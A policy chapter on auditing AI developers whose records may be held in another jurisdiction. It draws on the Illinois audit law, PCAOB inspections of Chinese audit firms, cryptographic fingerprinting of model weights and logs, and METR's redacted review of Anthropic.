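An auditor also has to decide how far to trust the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. Hiding records abroad would defeat most audits below the top level, because they depend on the developer's good faith.

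Auditors therefore need the developer's evidence for any audit of what a company knew or how it makes decisions. They need it much less for the hiring model in the test case, because B's regulator can learn a lot about the model by testing it with invented CVs and examining the scores that employers already hold.

### The Illinois audit

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 can't be done from outside. The auditor checks whether a large frontier developer has complied with the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, including the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself. Wilson Sonsini explains that the developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary but may impose security and confidentiality protocols.

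| Who | What they may see |
|---|---|
| The auditor | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes |
| The state emergency agency and attorney general | The redacted audit report, reports of serious incidents, and assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models |
| The public | The developer's framework, a summary of the audit and the redacted report |

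The access duty depends on what the auditor needs, so storing a risk assessment in C doesn't exempt it. But a developer could exploit the security protocols. It might reasonably insist that auditors read the most sensitive files on its own premises. If those premises were in C and C refused the auditors visas, they couldn't read the files.

An auditor who meets a refusal has no power to search or compel, and only the attorney general can sue. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) lists failing to have a third party perform the audit among the violations that carry civil penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.015% of that revenue, so the company would have more to fear from the publicity.

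In testimony against the bill in May 2026, the technology trade group NetChoice (2026) argued that frontier safety audits can't work yet because they have no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods. The objection has merit, because the Act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants wrote without AI models in mind. Congress may eventually fill some of these gaps. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft under which the federal government would license the organizations that audit large frontier developers.

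### American inspections of Chinese audit firms

A foreign government has already kept audit evidence from financial regulators. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's past audits and read the working papers, the firm's record of what it checked. Foreign firms that audit US-listed companies must also register and accept inspections.

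China refused to allow this, citing sovereignty and state secrets, so the firms could not obey both American and Chinese law. In December 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks with withholding papers it needed for fraud investigations. A judge ordered a six-month suspension in 2014, but the firms appealed, and in 2015 they settled for $500,000 each. A 2013 agreement let the PCAOB request papers for particular investigations but gave it no right to inspect.

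The firms were in China because their clients were, and they had created the papers there, so this was not arbitrage. But Chinese companies went on raising money in New York while the PCAOB could not check their auditors' work, which is the result a developer in C would hope for.

In April 2020 the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee, listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $310 million of sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. Under the PCAOB's (2022) description, the law works in three steps:

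1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting audit firms there completely.
2. The SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms.
3. If this happens three years in a row, the SEC bans trading in those companies' shares. Congress cut the period to two years in December 2022.

The threat was to companies that wanted American investors' money, and the Chinese government had reason to protect them. On 26 August 2022, about 20 months after the law passed, the government signed an agreement with the PCAOB. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, giving up the market as LinkedIn had in Russia.

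The PCAOB set three conditions for complete access. It had to be able to choose firms and audits for inspection without consulting Chinese officials, see working papers with nothing removed and keep what it needed, and interview anyone who had worked on the audits. It then tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and deliberately included types of audit that China had previously treated as too sensitive.

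The PCAOB reported that Chinese authorities withheld nothing, and on 15 December 2022 it withdrew its finding that they were obstructing it. The inspection reports, published in May 2023, described serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, meaning the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB had said the early findings resembled those from first inspections elsewhere, so Chinese firms may not have been unusually bad. The result shows how many serious errors an auditor can make unnoticed when nobody inspects its work.

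Access has continued, at least formally. In July 2025 the PCAOB barred Centurion ZD, a small Hong Kong firm, and fined it $75,000 over its audits of Luckin and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025). The PCAOB's undated page *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* showed no finding of obstruction in effect as of its last update.

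But the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators on 12 February 2026 that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). He questioned whether competent auditors working by American rules had robust access. These are suspicions rather than findings, and the PCAOB can issue a new determination at any time if it has evidence.

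The precedent supports the claim that an AI developer's evidence can be out of reach, but it also shows the claim's limits. Fines on the audit firms achieved little, but regulators got access to the files after a credible threat to shut the companies out of the market. B could make a similar threat, but it would work only if C cared about access to B's market. C's government might do very little to keep one hiring tool on sale there, even if it would do a great deal to keep hundreds of its companies listed in New York.

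### What inspection access changed

Economists have used the same disputes to measure the value of inspections. Besides China, Germany kept the PCAOB out until 2012, France until 2013 and Belgium until 2021. Auditors in these countries worked under the same American rules for their US-listed clients, but only some could expect an inspection.

Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive the next year, and they reported more material weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries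 allowing inspection already had better auditors.

The study varied whether inspectors could visit, so its results include the effect of expecting a visit as well as the effect of receiving one. If expecting an audit also affects how AI developers behave, a developer that puts its records out of reach undermines auditing before anyone asks for them, because its staff can stop worrying about what an auditor would find.

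Krishnan, Krishnan and Song (2017) found that after a foreign auditor's first inspection, its US-listed clients reported fewer of the unexplained accounting adjustments that often indicate manipulation than they had before. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found improvements even among inspected auditors' clients that weren't listed in the United States.

Clients seem to value having their auditors inspected. Aobdia and Shroff (2017) found that foreign auditors gained between 4% and 6% in market share relative to uninspected competitors after the PCAOB published a report on them. An employer choosing between two hiring tools might similarly prefer the one whose developer allows audits, and a developer that hid its records would lose that advantage.

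These studies could be confounded, because governments that refused inspections may have differed from others in ways that changed over the same years. The measures are also indirect, since an auditor who issues more warnings could just be more cautious. But four studies with different designs found effects in the same direction. No comparable data exist for AI auditors, who have barely started.

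### How auditors report missing evidence

When financial auditors can't get evidence, their response depends on how much of the accounts it affects. Suppose a company with assets of €100 million lists €8 million of stock in a warehouse in C, and C won't let the auditors visit. If they can't verify the stock any other way, they issue a qualified opinion, which means that the accounts are fair except for the stock, on which they can't comment. If the warehouse supposedly holds €60 million of stock, the missing evidence affects the accounts as a whole, and the auditors issue a disclaimer, which means that they give no opinion.

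When management causes the gap in evidence, the auditors must ask it to stop. If it refuses, they must tell the board, and in serious cases they should resign if they can. The SEC does not accept accounts with a qualified opinion or a disclaimer of opinion if the reason is missing evidence. A listed company that locks its auditors out therefore can't meet its filing duties, even if it argues that C's law required the lockout.

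AI law has no rule this clear. Under the Illinois Act, an auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any deviations and recommend improvements. Because auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards, they can arguably decline to give an opinion. But the Act doesn't bar a developer from selling a model if its auditor declines, and the attorney general would have to bring a case.

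The EU has a bigger gap for tools like the one in the test case. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring system generally assesses its own conformity, so there is no outside auditor who could refuse to give an opinion, and the authority finds out what is missing only if it asks.

B could close the gap by requiring the developer to get an outside audit opinion before selling its tool to employers, and by treating a disclaimer of opinion as a failed audit. The auditor wouldn't have to prove that the missing report contained the 0.6 ratio. This is simpler than an adverse inference, which would require a judge to decide what the missing evidence would have shown.

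It would also give the developer a reason to find a lenient auditor. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that wants its contract renewed might overlook a missing folder. Financial auditing has the same problem, which is why the PCAOB exists. An audit system for AI would eventually need someone to inspect the auditors, and that inspector would need access to working papers that the auditors might also keep in C.

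### Whether the worst evidence would disappear

The argument assumes that developers would hide evidence when it matters. Frontier laboratories probably wouldn't, and perhaps only a small minority of smaller firms would. But even rare concealment could do a lot of damage.

Suppose 100 developers sell hiring tools in B and ten of them have a test report as bad as the 0.6 one. If five of those ten move their records and nobody else does, auditors can still examine 95% of the developers, but they miss half of the serious cases. The cooperation rate would make the audit system look much more effective than it is.

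However, if the other 95 produce their records on request, the five are easy to spot because they say their records are stuck in C, and B's regulator can send its best investigators to those firms. If B let excuses based on foreign law become common, the five could hide more safely among innocent companies that also had trouble producing records.

Illinois's audits cover only large frontier developers, which are the least likely to need monitoring for jurisdictional arbitrage. That scope makes sense for catastrophic risk, but it leaves out the small firms with the most to gain from hiding a report.

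### Remote inspection

Regulators have several partial substitutes for evidence held in C. One is remote inspection, in which officials in B test the model or read records over a connection to the developer's servers. Officials don't have to travel. The developer doesn't have to send its files anywhere, which answers its objection that a copy of the weights might be stolen.

Remote inspection depends on the developer's cooperation, since the developer decides what the inspectors can open. It may also violate C's law. When Ireland's regulator fined TikTok, it treated opening a European file from China as a transfer to China. C's government could likewise treat an inspector in B reading a file stored in C as a transfer to B, and prosecute the developer for disclosing it.

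The PCAOB's staff instead worked in Hong Kong, which China accepted and where they could question people face to face. B could propose something similar, such as a room in a third country where the developer brings complete records for inspection.

### Fingerprints lodged in advance

The cryptographic hashes suggested earlier for daily logs can fingerprint any file, including model weights. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same code. Hashing the example one-terabyte model at 1 gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes.

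Suppose B requires the developer to give the regulator fingerprints of its weights, logs and decision records as it creates them. The fingerprints don't reveal the contents, so the developer's secrets are safe. If the developer produces a file in a dispute two years later, the regulator can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the stored one to see whether the file is the original.

- **Weights.** If the developer retrains the model after the first complaint and presents the new version as the old one, the codes won't match. The regulator still has to check that the fingerprinted model is the one that scored the applicants, by putting some of their CVs through it and comparing the results.
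- **Logs.** The developer can fingerprint each entry, then fingerprint the codes in pairs, and repeat until one code covers the whole day. An inspector can then verify any one entry among a million using just 20 other codes. The developer should add a random number to each entry first, or someone could work out a short entry by trying every possible score.
- **Decision records.** If the developer has lodged 40 fingerprints for its pre-launch tests and hands over 39 documents, the regulator knows that one is missing and when the developer wrote it.

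This takes few resources and would work wherever the files are, but a file can't be recovered from its fingerprint. If the developer refuses to produce the 0.6 report, the regulator can prove that a file exists but doesn't know what it contains. Fingerprinting means a developer that withholds a file has to refuse openly, which helps only if B has a penalty for refusing.

Fingerprints also can't show that a record was accurate or complete when the developer lodged it. The regulator can partly check logs against the employers' records. If employers in B received 2,000 scores and the day's fingerprint covers 1,940 entries, 60 are missing. No outsider has a matching list of internal documents, so a developer could leave out the worst report or never write it. The EU AI Act and the three American state laws don't require fingerprints of any of these files.

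### Duties on the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that frontier AI laws should apply to large developers as companies, whatever models they make. The laws might cover, for example, any company that spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on AI research and development. Laws usually apply based on the amount of computation behind a model, which they argue is a poor proxy for danger because developers can now make small models much more capable by other means. They add that this approach misses risks that don't come from any model, such as lax vetting of staff.

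Parts of the proposal would help with evidence held abroad, though it wasn't designed for that problem. A law that applies to a whole company directly covers its risk assessments, security practices and internal decisions, so auditors don't have to show that a document relates to a particular model. The law could also require companies to report new capabilities and dangerous behaviour at regular intervals. The regulator would then have the information before any dispute, when the developer has less reason to hide it.

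Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider companies that split their spending among several entities to stay below the trigger. They answer that American law already disregards such arrangements in other fields, as when banking regulation treats companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. A regulator could apply the same idea to records. If the whole group owes the duty, a parent can't withhold test reports on the ground that they belong to its subsidiary in C. The OVHcloud dispute might have been simpler under such a statute, since the Canadian judge had to infer control and presence from the group's website and earlier conduct.

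But B still has to enforce the duty against somebody, and treating the parent and subsidiary as one company doesn't create an office or a bank account in B. Ball and Ramakrishnan also exclude narrow, task-specific systems, so their proposal would not cover a small hiring firm. They admit that it may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier.

They also point out that if a law took effect only when a model showed dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. Punishing companies for what an audit finds in their records creates the same incentive, and fewer developers would write reports like the 0.6 report. The duty to file a bias test before launch, suggested earlier, would counter this.

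### METR's review of Anthropic

An auditor can have access to evidence but be unable to share it. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

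*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. The benchmark data gave 1.9 in the main analysis and 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, so the judgment depended a good deal on other evidence. Most of what METR found informative was never made public.

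METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and its stated reason was that the removed evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could say where redactions mattered and whether its findings depended on them, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

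Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If AI is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how would help rivals and might make the AI race more dangerous. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But a developer with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, and readers couldn't tell the difference.

METR's second review shows how much redaction can matter. Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI that was not yet twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds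 it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold, which readers of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

None of this involved a border. Anthropic and METR are both American, and the data stayed where they were. METR also saw the evidence, which an auditor facing a developer in C would not. METR had worked under milder limits in October 2025, when it read both versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and judged the redactions justified on balance (METR, 2025).

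Access was still voluntary. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. A developer under such an arrangement does not need to move a damaging file abroad, because it can refuse to share it.

In mid-October, while METR's assessment was still under way, Anthropic agreed to tighter terms for a new arrangement. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get employee-like access, including company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. However, Anthropic can end the arrangement, and no law requires other developers to copy it.

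Like METR's readers, Illinois officials will receive only a redacted audit report. If auditors in Illinois could comment on redactions as METR can, officials would at least know which conclusions rest on evidence they haven't seen. The developer must keep the unredacted report but could store it in C, in which case the attorney general would do better to ask the auditor for a copy.
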